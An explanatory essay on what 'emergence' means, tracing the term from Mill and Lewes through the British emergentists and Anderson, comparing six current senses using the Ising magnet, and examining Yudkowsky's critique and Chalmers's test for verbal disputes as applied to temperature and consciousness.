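# Defining emergence: why undefined claims say little and why disputes over the word persist

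## What do people mean when they call something emergent?

Emergence is a term in philosophy and the sciences for the way a whole can have properties, or behave in ways, that seem to go beyond its parts. Writers have applied it to magnets, ant colonies, tornadoes, consciousness and the abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. An emergence claim is a statement that some property or behaviour of a system is emergent. Every such claim involves two descriptions of one system. At the micro level, one describes the system by its parts: a gas is so many molecules, each with a position and a speed. At the macro level, one describes it as a whole: the gas has a temperature and a pressure. The two vocabularies differ. It makes no sense to give a single molecule a temperature, as Rizi (2026) points out in *What is emergence, after all?*

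Most accounts of emergence share two ideas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* calls dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust in it, yet a person can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing any particle physics. Writers disagree when they try to specify what autonomy means. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence has no single accepted definition. This is partly because people in different fields adopted the word at different times to deal with different problems.

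### From Mill to Anderson

The idea of emergence is older than the word. In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* in *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes combine. In the first, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, so anyone who knows the separate effects can predict it. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. In the second, which Mill illustrated with chemistry, the joint effect is not such a sum. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and chemists in Mill's day had to try a new combination to find out what it would do. Mill called the new laws that apply in such cases "heteropathic".

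Mill thought the properties of a compound would never be the sum of the properties of its elements, but that they might still be predictable. If there was a fixed relation between the compound's properties and those of its elements, a chemist who found it could foresee a compound before making it. Mill was less hopeful about living things, because he thought the laws of life would never follow from the laws of the ingredients alone. So one chapter already contained two ideas that people now call emergence: a whole that is not the sum of its parts, and a whole that nobody can derive from them.

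George Henry Lewes, another English philosopher, coined the word in the second volume of *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875, p. 412), in a discussion of force and cause. He called some effects "resultants", such as the orbit of a planet, which a student can work out by combining two motions. Where nobody can trace how each factor contributed to the product, he wrote, "I propose to call the effect an emergent". Secondary sources disagree about the date. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) dates the coinage to 1877 and gives as the earliest definition a sentence about evolution, in which each stage is "at once an emergence and a continuance". The later date may come from *The Physical Basis of Mind*, which Lewes published in 1877.

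The sentence about evolution concerns the order in which things appear in nature, while the 1875 definition concerns what an investigator can trace. Lewes therefore wrote that a mathematical formula might some day express how hydrogen and oxygen become water, and that "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". On the next page, Lewes granted that, strictly speaking, every real effect is an emergent, because nobody ever knows all the factors with complete accuracy.

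The British emergentists of the 1920s turned the word into a doctrine about nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Samuel Alexander, C. Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad under this name, with Mill as their forerunner. Alexander held in 1920 that life is a new quality which an investigator must accept with "natural piety", because it has no explanation. Morgan's 1922 lectures on the subject at St Andrews became a book, *Emergent Evolution*. Broad gave the strictest version in 1925. He held that the characteristic properties of an emergent whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts, whether studied alone or in other wholes. In Broad's view, the same parts in the same arrangement always give the same property, but no one could deduce the property from them, so the formula that Lewes hoped for would never be found.

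According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine lost ground soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry wore away the boundaries between neighbouring sciences. Interest returned in the 1970s with the study of complex systems. *More Is Different*, a paper by the physicist Anderson (1972) that scientists still quote, argued against the view that only research on elementary particles is fundamental. Anderson fully accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. One of his examples was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some metals at low temperature. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it thirty years before they did so.

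Anderson's 1972 essay does not use the word "emergent". He used it later, in a 1991 column that looked back on the essay, *Is Complexity Physics?*, where he explained it to physicists as an old philosophical term for properties that do not already exist in the underlying system. That explanation made him sound closer to Broad than his 1972 argument allows. Broad thought that even a perfect reasoner could not derive such properties from the parts. Anderson thought that working upwards from the parts was "all but impossible" for physicists and that the higher levels needed new concepts, but he never suggested that anything besides the basic laws was at work.

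### Six senses in use today

In the loosest sense, a property is emergent when the whole has it and no part does. A wall of a thousand one-kilogram bricks, for example, weighs a ton, which no single brick does. The philosopher Olivier Sartenaer objects in *Sixteen Years Later* that this definition makes the wall's weight emergent, even though the most radical reductionist would agree that the wall weighs a ton.

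Biologists and people who build simulations often use the word differently, to mean order that arises without anyone in charge. In a flock, each bird avoids collisions, matches the heading of the birds near it and stays close to them. As a result, the flock steers around obstacles although no bird leads it. In this sense, the word refers to how the behaviour comes about, whether or not it is hard to work out. Flocking isn't especially hard to work out, since a programmer can write those three rules into a simulation and watch the flock form.

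Here, a macro property is called weakly emergent when it follows from the micro facts but is hard to derive from them. Superconductivity was an example during the thirty years it went unexplained. Authors define "hard" in different ways, some of them formal, and the choice matters a good deal. Philosophers also use the term more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses it for any kind of emergence that is compatible with physicalism, the thesis that the physical facts fix all the others.

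Strong emergence is a newer name for Broad's idea. A macro property is strongly emergent when it does not follow from the micro facts and laws, even in principle. Consciousness is the usual candidate. If consciousness is strongly emergent, someone with a complete physical description of a brain and unlimited computing power still could not deduce that its owner feels pain. People still disagree about whether anything is strongly emergent.

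Many physicists and students of complex systems use a more practical test. They call a property emergent when it belongs to a macro description that predicts the system on its own. An engineer who studies the flow of water could in theory follow the position and momentum of every molecule. In practice the engineer uses a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and predicts the flow with the equations of fluid dynamics, which don't mention molecules. Such a self-sufficient set of variables and laws is called an effective theory, and the step from many micro variables to a few macro ones is called coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues regard passing this test as the minimum for any emergence claim, and they add that nothing needs to change abruptly. The macro property can also be easy to derive. Rizi counts temperature as emergent even though it is essentially the average kinetic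 energy of the molecules.

In the newest sense, which comes from research on language models, an ability is emergent if it appears abruptly as models grow, or if nobody trained the model to have it. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition as an example of abrupt appearance. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, got 1% of the sums right, while one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Other researchers have called analogical reasoning emergent because it was not an explicit goal of training, regardless of how abruptly it appeared. An ability can meet either criterion without meeting the other, and Krakauer and colleagues think that neither has much to do with emergence in the technical sense.

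### One magnet, six verdicts

A fridge magnet sticks because the spins of its electrons, each a tiny magnet, line up. Heat disturbs this alignment, so the magnetization, which measures how closely the spins align, shrinks as the temperature rises and reaches zero at a critical temperature of around 450 °C. Physicists study this with the Ising model, a grid in which each point has a spin that points up or down and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they align. These facts are not disputed, but whether the loss of magnetism at a definite temperature counts as *emergent* depends on which sense of the word is meant.

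| Sense of "emergent" | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A property the parts lack | Yes | A single spin has no critical temperature |
| Behaviour without central control | Yes | Spins interact with their neighbours, and none directs the rest |
| Hard to derive from the parts (weak emergence) | Depends on "hard" | An exact solution exists for a flat grid but not for a three-dimensional one |
| Not derivable even in principle (strong emergence) | No | One micro-level equation covers both the magnetized and the unmagnetized state |
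| A macro description that predicts on its own | Yes | Magnetization follows its own law near the critical temperature |
| An ability that is abrupt or untrained | Depends on "abrupt" | The threshold is sharp but there is no jump, and nobody trains a magnet |

Even the plain "yes" in the first row depends on how one words the property. If the property is magnetism itself, rather than the temperature at which it disappears, the answer is "no", because every spin is already a magnet.

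The conclusion about macro description is better supported. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the magnetization $m$ of the three-dimensional Ising model follows the law $m \propto (T_c - T)^{0.326}$, where $T$ is the temperature. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour follows the same law near the point where the two become indistinguishable. A physicist can therefore predict how either quantity shrinks without knowing whether the parts are spins or molecules.

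That law also shows why "abrupt" is ambiguous. Because the exponent is small, moving ten times closer to the critical temperature cuts the magnetization by only a little more than half. The curve steepens without limit as the magnetization approaches zero, but it never jumps. The change is therefore abrupt if the word means a sharp threshold, but not if it means a gap in the curve.

The word "hard" is worse, because it depends on what counts as an answer. Lars Onsager published an exact solution for the two-dimensional model in 1944, according to *Scale invariance, fractal dynamics, and critical exponents at the phase transition* (2026). No exact formula is known for the critical temperature in three dimensions, according to *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* (2026). A common shortcut, which replaces the neighbours of each spin by an average, gives a value about a third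 too high, but physicists know the correct value to better than one part in ten million. So someone who wants a formula will call the critical temperature emergent in three dimensions but not in two, while someone content with an accurate number will not call it emergent in either case.

Nobody has found a solution for the flat sheet in a magnetic field, and Luo and Tian (2026), in *Droplets obstruct Onsager-type solutions of the Ising model in a magnetic field*, proved that a large class of formulas cannot work. Physicists calculate the magnetization from a quantity called the free energy. Luo and Tian showed that in two or more dimensions, at every fixed field strength outside a countable set, the free energy obeys no algebraic differential equation in the strength of the interaction between spins. This does not make the behaviour strongly emergent, because the micro-level rules still determine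 the free energy completely.

Whether something counts as emergent can also change over time. By Lewes's rule, the behaviour of the flat sheet without a field was an emergent until 1944 and a resultant afterwards, though only what physicists could calculate had changed.

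## Does calling something emergent explain anything?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that people usually explain nothing when they call something emergent. He compared emergence with phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, and with vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special force. In both cases people had named a puzzle and mistaken the name for an explanation, and Yudkowsky thought they were doing the same with emergence.

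He starts from a common definition of emergence as large-scale behaviour that arises from the interaction of many small elements. Taken literally, that covers everything larger than a single quark, one of the particles inside protons and neutrons. Calling a market crash emergent then means only that the crash is not a quark, which doesn't explain why it happened.

The label therefore doesn't help anyone predict anything. A person who hears that intelligence is emergent expects the same behaviour from minds as before. But according to Yudkowsky, people who hear the word feel that they have learned a new fact, so they stop wondering how neurons produce intelligence, although this is as mysterious as ever. The claim that they stop wondering is about psychology, and his only evidence for it was how often he had heard people talk like this.

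Yudkowsky suggested two exercises. The first is to delete the word "emergent". "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which seems to tell the reader just as much. The second is to replace "emergent" with "magical". A reader told that intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing can predict just as much as one told that it is an emergent product.

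He had no objection to "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. Chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and a physicist who says so can point to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how charged particles and light interact. Anyone can judge that theory on its merits. For ant colonies, he proposed a claim that, unlike "the colony's behaviour is emergent", could turn out to be false: models that contain only individual ants, with no variables for the colony as a whole, predict some of what the colony does.

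Judging a sentence by this standard often requires reading further. Next Big Idea Club's *Where Intelligence Really Comes From*, an introduction to a book by the psychologists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, opens with the idea that every thought "emerges from billions of simple brain cells working together". On its own, this explains no more than the sentence about neurons firing. But Suri and McClelland have spent their careers on neural networks, which model how simple connected units produce complex behaviour, and Yudkowsky was asking for a model like that.

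### Two ways of saying nothing

A word that fails these exercises may have no definition, or it may have one that excludes nothing. People often confuse these two faults.

Suppose someone says that the loss of magnetism in a hot magnet is emergent, without saying in which sense. The claim is true in some senses and false in others, so a listener can't tell what the speaker would accept as evidence against it. The listener can fix this by asking which sense the speaker means. Asking won't help with the definition that Yudkowsky quoted, which is clear enough but covers everything anyone would want to discuss, so it can only be fixed by narrowing it.

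Bayes's rule, which gives the effect of an observation $D$ on the odds between a claim $C$ and a rival claim $R$, makes the difference more exact:

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each claim. If the observation has a probability of, say, 0.6 whether or not a label applies, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Under the definition that covers everything above quarks, a market crash is certain to be emergent, so there is no rival claim to compare. If the word is undefined, nobody can calculate the ratio, because nobody can say how probable the observation is if the claim is true.

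A biologist can test the claim "No single ant directs the route", about a trail between an ants' nest and some food, by removing the ant that seems to be leading. (All the figures here are illustrative.) She starts with even odds between this claim and its rival, that one ant is in charge. If no ant directs the route, the route survives the removal with probability 0.95. If one does, the probability is 0.3, since she may have picked the wrong ant. The route survives, which is about 3.2 times as likely if no ant is in charge (0.95 to 0.3), so the probability of the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.76. If the route had collapsed, the probability would have fallen to about 0.07.

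The claim also changes what the biologist should expect. If she gives even odds that no ant is in charge, she should put the chance that the route will survive at 0.625, the average of 0.95 and 0.3. Someone who already believes that no ant is in charge will put it at 0.95. Yudkowsky complained that the word "emergent" alone never changes anyone's expectations like this.

The choice of experiment matters too. If the biologist removes one ant at random from a colony of thousands, the route will very probably survive even if it has a leader, because the leader will almost certainly still be there. The route's survival is then about equally likely under both claims, so it barely changes the odds.

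An undefined word can still be informative, because listeners can guess what it means. Suppose a trusted colleague calls the route emergent, and the biologist thinks it equally likely that the colleague means "no ant directs it" or only "it's bigger than a quark". The expected chance of survival rises from 0.625 to about 0.79. Saying plainly that no ant directs the route would have raised it to 0.95, so the missing definition made the colleague's claim less informative here. This doesn't settle whether researchers must define a term before they use it.

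### Ruling out a designer or a leader

Many readers replied to Yudkowsky that "emergent" does rule something out, namely design or central control. On this view, someone who calls life emergent is saying that we don't need a designer to explain it.

One reader gave the example of a traffic jam. If a ten-car pile-up has closed five of a road's six lanes, the pile-up explains the jam. But jams also form without any accident, because drivers brake when the car in front brakes. The distinction matters in practice because the police can end only the first kind of jam by towing away wrecks.

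This reply succeeds, at least for people who use the word in this sense. The ant calculation relied on the same idea, but the phrase "no single ant directs the route" changed the odds, and the biologist could have said that without using the word "emergent". The phrase also doesn't explain how ants find their way to food. It rules out one kind of explanation, and the biologist still has to look for another, perhaps a model of the scent trails that ants lay down and follow.

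### What isn't emergent?

Yudkowsky pressed his critics to say what emergence is not. He also thought it suspicious that so many of them found the word useful but defined it differently.

In *The Reality of Emergence* (2017), DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the internet forum LessWrong, responded to this challenge by defining a property of a whole as emergent if it comes from the interaction of the parts and no part has it to any degree. Mass and electric charge are therefore not emergent, because the parts already have some. The weight of a brick wall isn't emergent either, so this definition avoids Sartenaer's objection to the looser one. DragonGod also predicted that if human consciousness is emergent, no single neuron is even slightly conscious. One conscious neuron would refute the claim, so it does rule something out, although there is no agreed way to check a neuron for consciousness.

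Calling something emergent doesn't rule out much. A commenter on *The Reality of Emergence* replied that almost everything except mass would still count as emergent, even the distance between two oranges, since neither orange contains it. On this reading, "consciousness is an emergent property of quarks" means little more than "consciousness is not mass". The commenter compared "emergent" to "nonapple", a word that applies to nearly everything and so conveys almost no information.

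How much a statement tells people also depends on what they already believed. In information theory, learning that a claim is true gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, where $p is the probability one had assigned to it. Someone who is already 99% sure that single neurons aren't conscious gets about 0.014 bits from hearing that they aren't, while someone who is undecided gets a full bit. Other commenters pointed out that the claim is news to some people, since some believe that consciousness comes from an indivisible soul and some researchers seriously ask whether particles could be conscious.

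DragonGod's better argument compared "emergent" with "recursive". A recursive algorithm solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by splitting it into two smaller lists and sorting each in the same way. The sentence "quicksort is a recursive algorithm" loses information if "recursive" is deleted or replaced with "magical", even though nobody could write quicksort from that sentence alone. So a word can be informative without being an explanation.

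That much is right, and it shows that the deletion exercise tests a particular word in a particular sense. But "recursive" rules out many algorithms, and a programmer can also use it to work out the running time by adding up the times for the smaller lists. "Emergent", as DragonGod defined it, rules out very little, and nothing comparable follows from it.

The claim about neurons would tell people a great deal if it were read more boldly. The commenter who brought up the oranges imagined every possible way to connect 100 billion neurons. The modest claim is that at least one of the resulting systems is conscious, although no single neuron is. The bold claim is that most of the systems are conscious, because consciousness appears once there are enough neurons. The commenter suspected people of defending the modest claim while enjoying the appeal of the bold one. Another commenter doubted that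 anyone held the bold view.

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer Danny Hillis wrote that it would be "very convenient" if intelligence arose from randomly connected neurons in the way that snowflakes arise from water molecules, because engineers might then build a thinking machine simply by hooking parts together. Hillis was describing a hope, but engineers could test it by connecting artificial neurons at random and seeing what the result can do.

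### Superconductivity and its absence

One reader told Yudkowsky that superconductivity and ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism a fridge magnet has, were perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed and added, "So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. That's the problem." A reader called Perplexed objected that a piece of metal that doesn't superconduct is made of smaller pieces that don't superconduct either, so nothing new appears in the whole and the absence of superconductivity is not emergent.

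Another reader noticed that the two of them may have meant different things by "non-superconductivity". It can mean ordinary conduction, in which the metal has some resistance. A single particle doesn't conduct this way, so ordinary conduction is emergent in the same way as superconductivity. But it can also mean just lacking superconductivity, which is as true of one electron as of a whole wire.

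People were still arguing about this exchange in 2025, in the comments on a LessWrong post called *Emergence Spirals*. One commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's reply fails on either reading. If he meant ordinary conduction, the reply fails because two different properties can both be emergent. If he meant the mere absence of superconductivity, the reply would work if that absence were also emergent, but it isn't.

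The second half of this verdict concedes slightly too much to Yudkowsky. Even if a property and its absence were both emergent, the word could still be informative. People can see whether or not an apple is red, but there are many properties they can't see, so calling a property "visible" still tells them something. "Emergent" would be empty only if it applied to every property, and the exchange about superconductivity doesn't show that it does.

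Perplexed's test also has a gap, because its result depends on what counts as a part. Half a superconducting wire still superconducts, so superconductivity is not emergent if the parts are pieces of wire, but it is if they are single atoms. Anyone who uses the test has to define the parts first.

*Emergence Spirals* draws a different contrast, reserving "emergent" for wholes that are more complex than the sum of their parts and "more closely aligned" with some large-scale phenomenon than with those parts. An eye consists of cells, as a toe does, but it works like a camera. Eyes have evolved separately many times from different materials, yet it still makes sense to call them all eyes. Traffic also produces heat and noise, but the post does not count these as emergent because they increase disorder.

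This contrast would be useful if people could apply it, but commenters immediately asked what "complex" and "aligned" meant. When one asked for a version without "complex", the post's author replaced it with "intricately ordered" and described alignment as following the same pattern. That is clearer, but it still gives no rule for comparing how closely an eye follows the pattern of a camera with how closely it follows the pattern of a cell. Excluding heat also conflicts with Rizi, who counts temperature as a standard example of emergence, so even people who agree that the word excludes something can disagree about what it excludes.

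Another commenter thought the exercise missed the point, because inventing a second use of the word does not answer Yudkowsky's criticism of the first. The author replied that Yudkowsky had dismissed the word because some people use it vaguely, and that it would have been better to improve the definition. Both have a point, since a new definition can make the word useful in later claims but can't add content to claims by people who said "emergent" without that definition in mind.

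In *A better way of thinking about emergence* (2023), the network scientist Petter Holme proposes that "emergence" should name a kind of explanation, one that accounts for something at the macro level in terms of the micro level. Simulations of flocking birds are an example. "Causation" similarly names the kind that links events on the same level. Holme suggests dropping the contrast between emergent and non-emergent phenomena, and doubts that any non-emergent phenomena would need such an explanation.

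On this proposal, the word's wide application does no harm, because nobody would offer it as an explanation. Saying "it's emergent" would be like saying "it has causes". Holme also suggests replacing "emergence" with "causality" in a passage that praises emergence as the wonder behind life and language. The passage becomes silly, because whatever is impressive lies in the particular mechanism. Holme and Yudkowsky therefore agree on the main point, that calling something emergent does not explain it, although Holme would keep the noun and Yudkowsky would rather drop it.

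### A name for a gap

Some defenders mean weak emergence, the kind that is hard but not impossible to derive. One of them contrasted emergence, which people know they don't know yet, with magic, which nobody can ever know. For example, chemistry follows from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but calculating anything useful from it is so hard that chemists mostly rely on their own concepts.

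A critic answered by deleting the word from this example. The sentence still meant that chemistry follows from the equation and that the calculation is barely feasible. But the deletion only worked because the sentence had already described the gap in full. If two people have agreed that "emergent" means "follows from the parts in a way we cannot yet work out", they can use the word in place of that description, and deleting it from a shorter sentence would lose the information.

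Langton's ant, a simple computer simulation, shows how wide such a gap can be. The ant moves over a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves on. For roughly the first 10,000 steps it mostly leaves a mess. Then it settles into a repeating pattern of 104 steps that carries it off diagonally, building what people call a highway. A reader who raised this example called the highway emergent because he knew all the ant's rules but could not have predicted the highway from them without running the program.

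Yudkowsky asked one of these defenders whether emergence was a property of the thing itself or of someone's perspective on it, and if the latter, whether it described knowledge or ignorance. In this sense of the word, it describes both. The speaker knows the rules, or at least knows that they suffice, but does not know how to get from them to the result. The label therefore partly describes the speaker's knowledge, and it can stop applying once someone works out the derivation, as happened for the flat Ising sheet in 1944. Calling the highway emergent doesn't explain it, though the label can help someone decide whether to attempt a calculation or run a simulation.

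Using the word this way might also encourage curiosity. One reader said that, in his experience, scientists called something emergent to mark it as worth further research, the opposite of what Yudkowsky had noticed. Both relied on conversations and papers they had happened to see, without counting how often the word was used either way.

### Did Yudkowsky choose weak opponents?

A commenter on *Emergence Spirals* complained that Yudkowsky had criticized a version of emergence that its serious defenders would not recognize. The commenter said he quoted nobody who defended emergence, though he had quoted Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, when he criticized vitalism.

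Another commenter tried to find the missing opponents by searching the web for "the power of emergence". The first page of results included an interview with Steven Johnson, the author of a popular book on the subject, who called emergence "magical". This is weak evidence, because a search for such an enthusiastic phrase will mostly find enthusiastic writers. Even the commenter thought Johnson was speaking figuratively, and Johnson went on to explain how ants that follow simple rules can organize a colony without knowing what it needs.

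A better example came up in *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a later discussion of the essay. A reader there described a textbook on neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. According to the reader, the book says that some psychological phenomena may be impossible *in principle* to reduce to lower-level science because they are emergent. Here a respectable text uses emergence as a reason, as Yudkowsky said people do. But the remark is a side point in the introduction, and the reader thought it made no difference to the rest of the book.

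Yudkowsky could have found more to criticize in the early philosophers of emergence. Alexander's "natural piety" comes close to what Yudkowsky called "a sacred mystery to worship". Broad is harder to criticize. The charge that "emergent" fits everything does not apply to his claim, because successfully deducing a property from the parts would prove him wrong about that property. But even if Broad were right about some property, calling it emergent would not explain it, because he means that nobody can explain the property by deducing it from the parts.

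## How can one tell whether a dispute about emergence is only about the word?

Two physicists who agree about everything a magnet does can still argue about whether its loss of magnetism is emergent if they use the word in different senses. Other arguments about emergence continue after everyone has explained what they mean. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers described a way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

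His first example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left, because the squirrel always faces the tree and the man on the other side. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

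Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. The parties don't need to have definitions ready. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, calls the whale a fish, and the naturalist Linnaeus does not. They could agree that a whale looks like a fish and has lungs and warm blood, even if neither could define "fish" exactly.

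A dispute can also be verbal when one side uses the word incorrectly. Suppose English speakers all mean the same thing by "go round", and both people in James's story mean by it whatever other English speakers do. Then one of the two is wrong, but about English, not about the man or the squirrel.

On this account, whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the people involved disagree about, not on the sentence alone. If two people agree that the man circled some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over "the man went round the squirrel" is substantive, meaning that it remains when they restate their claims without the contested word. "Consciousness is emergent" may likewise start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another.

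### Barring the word

In Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, the parties stop using the contested word and its synonyms. They then look for a sentence without those terms that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

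The new sentence is part of the original dispute if agreeing that it is true, or agreeing that it is false, would lead reasonable disputants to agree about the original sentence. For example, two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer may still disagree, without using that word, about whether he stabbed the victim.

Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will find this harder, because they already agree about its size and orbit. They may still disagree about which use of "planet" would most help science. But resolving that disagreement would settle the question about Pluto only by settling how to use the word, so Chalmers doesn't count it.

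When each side has its own definition, they can replace the disputed word with subscripted terms. In a dispute about free will, one person may define freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Chalmers would have them drop "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. If they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their dispute is substantive. If they agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ can and can't do, they were arguing about a word.

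Yudkowsky had recommended much the same exercise in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they can't use the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they no longer disagree.

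The exercise can also expose a disagreement hidden by a shared word. Albert and Barry might seem to agree that Socrates is human, although Albert means that hemlock would kill him and Barry means that it wouldn't. Similarly, Yudkowsky suspected that futurists who all expected artificial intelligence within thirty years would turn out to expect quite different things if they couldn't use the term.

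Yudkowsky's rules are stricter than Chalmers's. He warns people not to invent a new word to replace the old one, and tells them to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead. Subscripts are harmless when the definitions behind them are clear, but definitions of emergence often aren't. Someone might define emergent₁ as "something over and above the parts", for example, and the subscript would hide how unclear that definition is. A review of the essay collection *Emergence in Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that such phrases themselves "cry out for clarification".

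### Temperature

Rizi counts temperature as emergent. In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim uses the temperature of a gas as an example of a property that scientists have reduced to the behaviour of molecules, so it isn't emergent in his sense. Suppose a physicist who talks like Rizi and a philosopher who talks like Kim argue about whether temperature is emergent.

The philosopher's sense depends on what Kim means by reduction. To reduce a property, one first defines it by what it does, then finds something at the micro level that does this, and explains how. A gene, for instance, is defined as whatever passes traits from parents to offspring. DNA turned out to do this, and molecular biology explains how.

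One could define temperature, roughly, as whatever makes a thermometer rise and evens out when two bodies touch. In a gas, the average kinetic energy of the molecules does this, because fast molecules pass energy to slow ones when they collide. Kim admits that the example is oversimplified, but it shows what he means by reduction. A property is emergent in his sense only if it cannot be reduced in this way.

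Now the two stop using "emergent", along with "novel" and "irreducible", and look for something else to disagree about. They agree that a single molecule has no temperature. They agree that someone who knew the mass and speed of every molecule could work out the temperature of the gas. For helium at rest in a tank, which has settled to a uniform temperature $T$, the average kinetic energy of an atom is

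$$\overline{E} = \tfrac{3}{2} k_B T$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. If the average is $6.2 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, both of them will calculate a temperature of about 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. They also agree that an engineer can use this temperature to predict the pressure in the tank without following any atom, and that temperature needs no law of nature beyond those that govern the atoms.

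With subscripts, emergent₁ can mean "belongs to a macro description that predicts on its own", and emergent₂ can mean "impossible to derive from the parts, even in principle". Both people say that temperature is emergent₁ but not emergent₂. They could still argue only about which meaning the plain word "emergent" should have.

They might really disagree about a related question. People still argue about why heat flows only from hot to cold when the basic laws for molecules work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Answering that question would not settle their original dispute, though, because they would still agree that the motion of the molecules fixes the temperature.

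The result holds only for these two people. If the physicist also believed that two tanks could have different temperatures even though their molecules were moving in exactly the same way, the same sentence would start a substantive dispute, because the physicist would be denying something the philosopher believes about gases.

### Consciousness

Chalmers's workshop paper *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) argues that consciousness is strongly emergent and defines strong emergence much as Broad did, by the impossibility of deduction. The later version, published as the chapter *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), adds that a strongly emergent phenomenon must arise from the lower level, as quoted by the website Closer To Truth.

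The addition is useful because one subject often cannot be reduced to another. In *Emergence* (2006), Kim points out that number theory cannot be reduced to hydrodynamics, the study of moving fluids. Yet no one thinks that numbers emerge from moving fluids.

Suppose someone disagrees with Chalmers about whether consciousness is strongly emergent, and they both stop using the word "emergent". They can still disagree about whether a person who knew every physical fact about the brain, and could reason perfectly, could deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers says that this person could not. If the two agreed about this and about the equivalent questions for other experiences, they would also agree about whether consciousness is strongly emergent, provided they both think that it arises from the brain. So their dispute is not just about the word.

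Chalmers gives two reasons for his answer. One is that a colour-blind scientist could know everything physical about brains and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. The other is that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. If the physical facts entailed the facts about experience, that world would contain a contradiction. It would also be a contradiction for two tanks of identical helium atoms, moving in the same way, to have different temperatures, and in that case people can see the contradiction once they understand what temperature is.

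Chalmers thinks that in the actual world, an exact copy of a brain would have the same experiences as the original. But he attributes this to extra laws of nature, which he calls psychophysical laws, that connect physical states with experiences. He compares them to the "trans-ordinal laws" that Broad thought were necessary to connect different levels of nature.

He also thinks that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could deduce where the molecules were, even though it may be hard to derive the laws of chemistry from those of physics. Strong emergence of this kind would therefore be rare, whereas emergence in Rizi's sense is everywhere.

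The most direct reply to Chalmers is to show how the deduction would go, and Kim describes what it would require. Suppose that being in pain means being in a state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically makes an animal recoil. If neuroscientists find a brain state that fits this description, anyone who knows that an animal is in that state can deduce that it is in pain. The definition adds no new fact about pain because it only gives the meaning of the word.

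Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between stimuli and behaviour, say that such a definition is complete. Kim thought that, at least for pain and other sensations, it leaves out how they feel. So although he was a leading critic of emergentism, he agreed with Chalmers that nobody could deduce the facts about sensations in this way.

Some physicalists have another reply to the story of the colour-blind scientist. They say that a scientist who sees red for the first time learns to recognize and imagine the colour but doesn't learn a new fact. This explains why studying the brain wouldn't be enough, just as reading about cycling isn't enough to ride a bicycle. But the reply seems incomplete, because the scientist could also wonder whether other people's experience of red is the same, and that looks like a question about a fact.

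Other physicalists accept that the deduction is impossible but deny that this calls for new laws. They say a description of neurons and the thought "this is what red looks like" can pick out the same state in two different ways. In a dissertation that defends emergentism, Watson also warns against drawing quick conclusions about where the divisions in nature lie from what an ideal reasoner could deduce. If these physicalists are right, consciousness could be strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition without the extra laws he thinks strong emergence requires.

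Chalmers's case is strongest against people who think they can already see how the deduction would go, since nobody has given one that both sides accept. It is weaker as an argument that nobody ever could give one. A world without consciousness seems coherent, which is some evidence that it is, but people can miss contradictions, especially in a subject they understand poorly.

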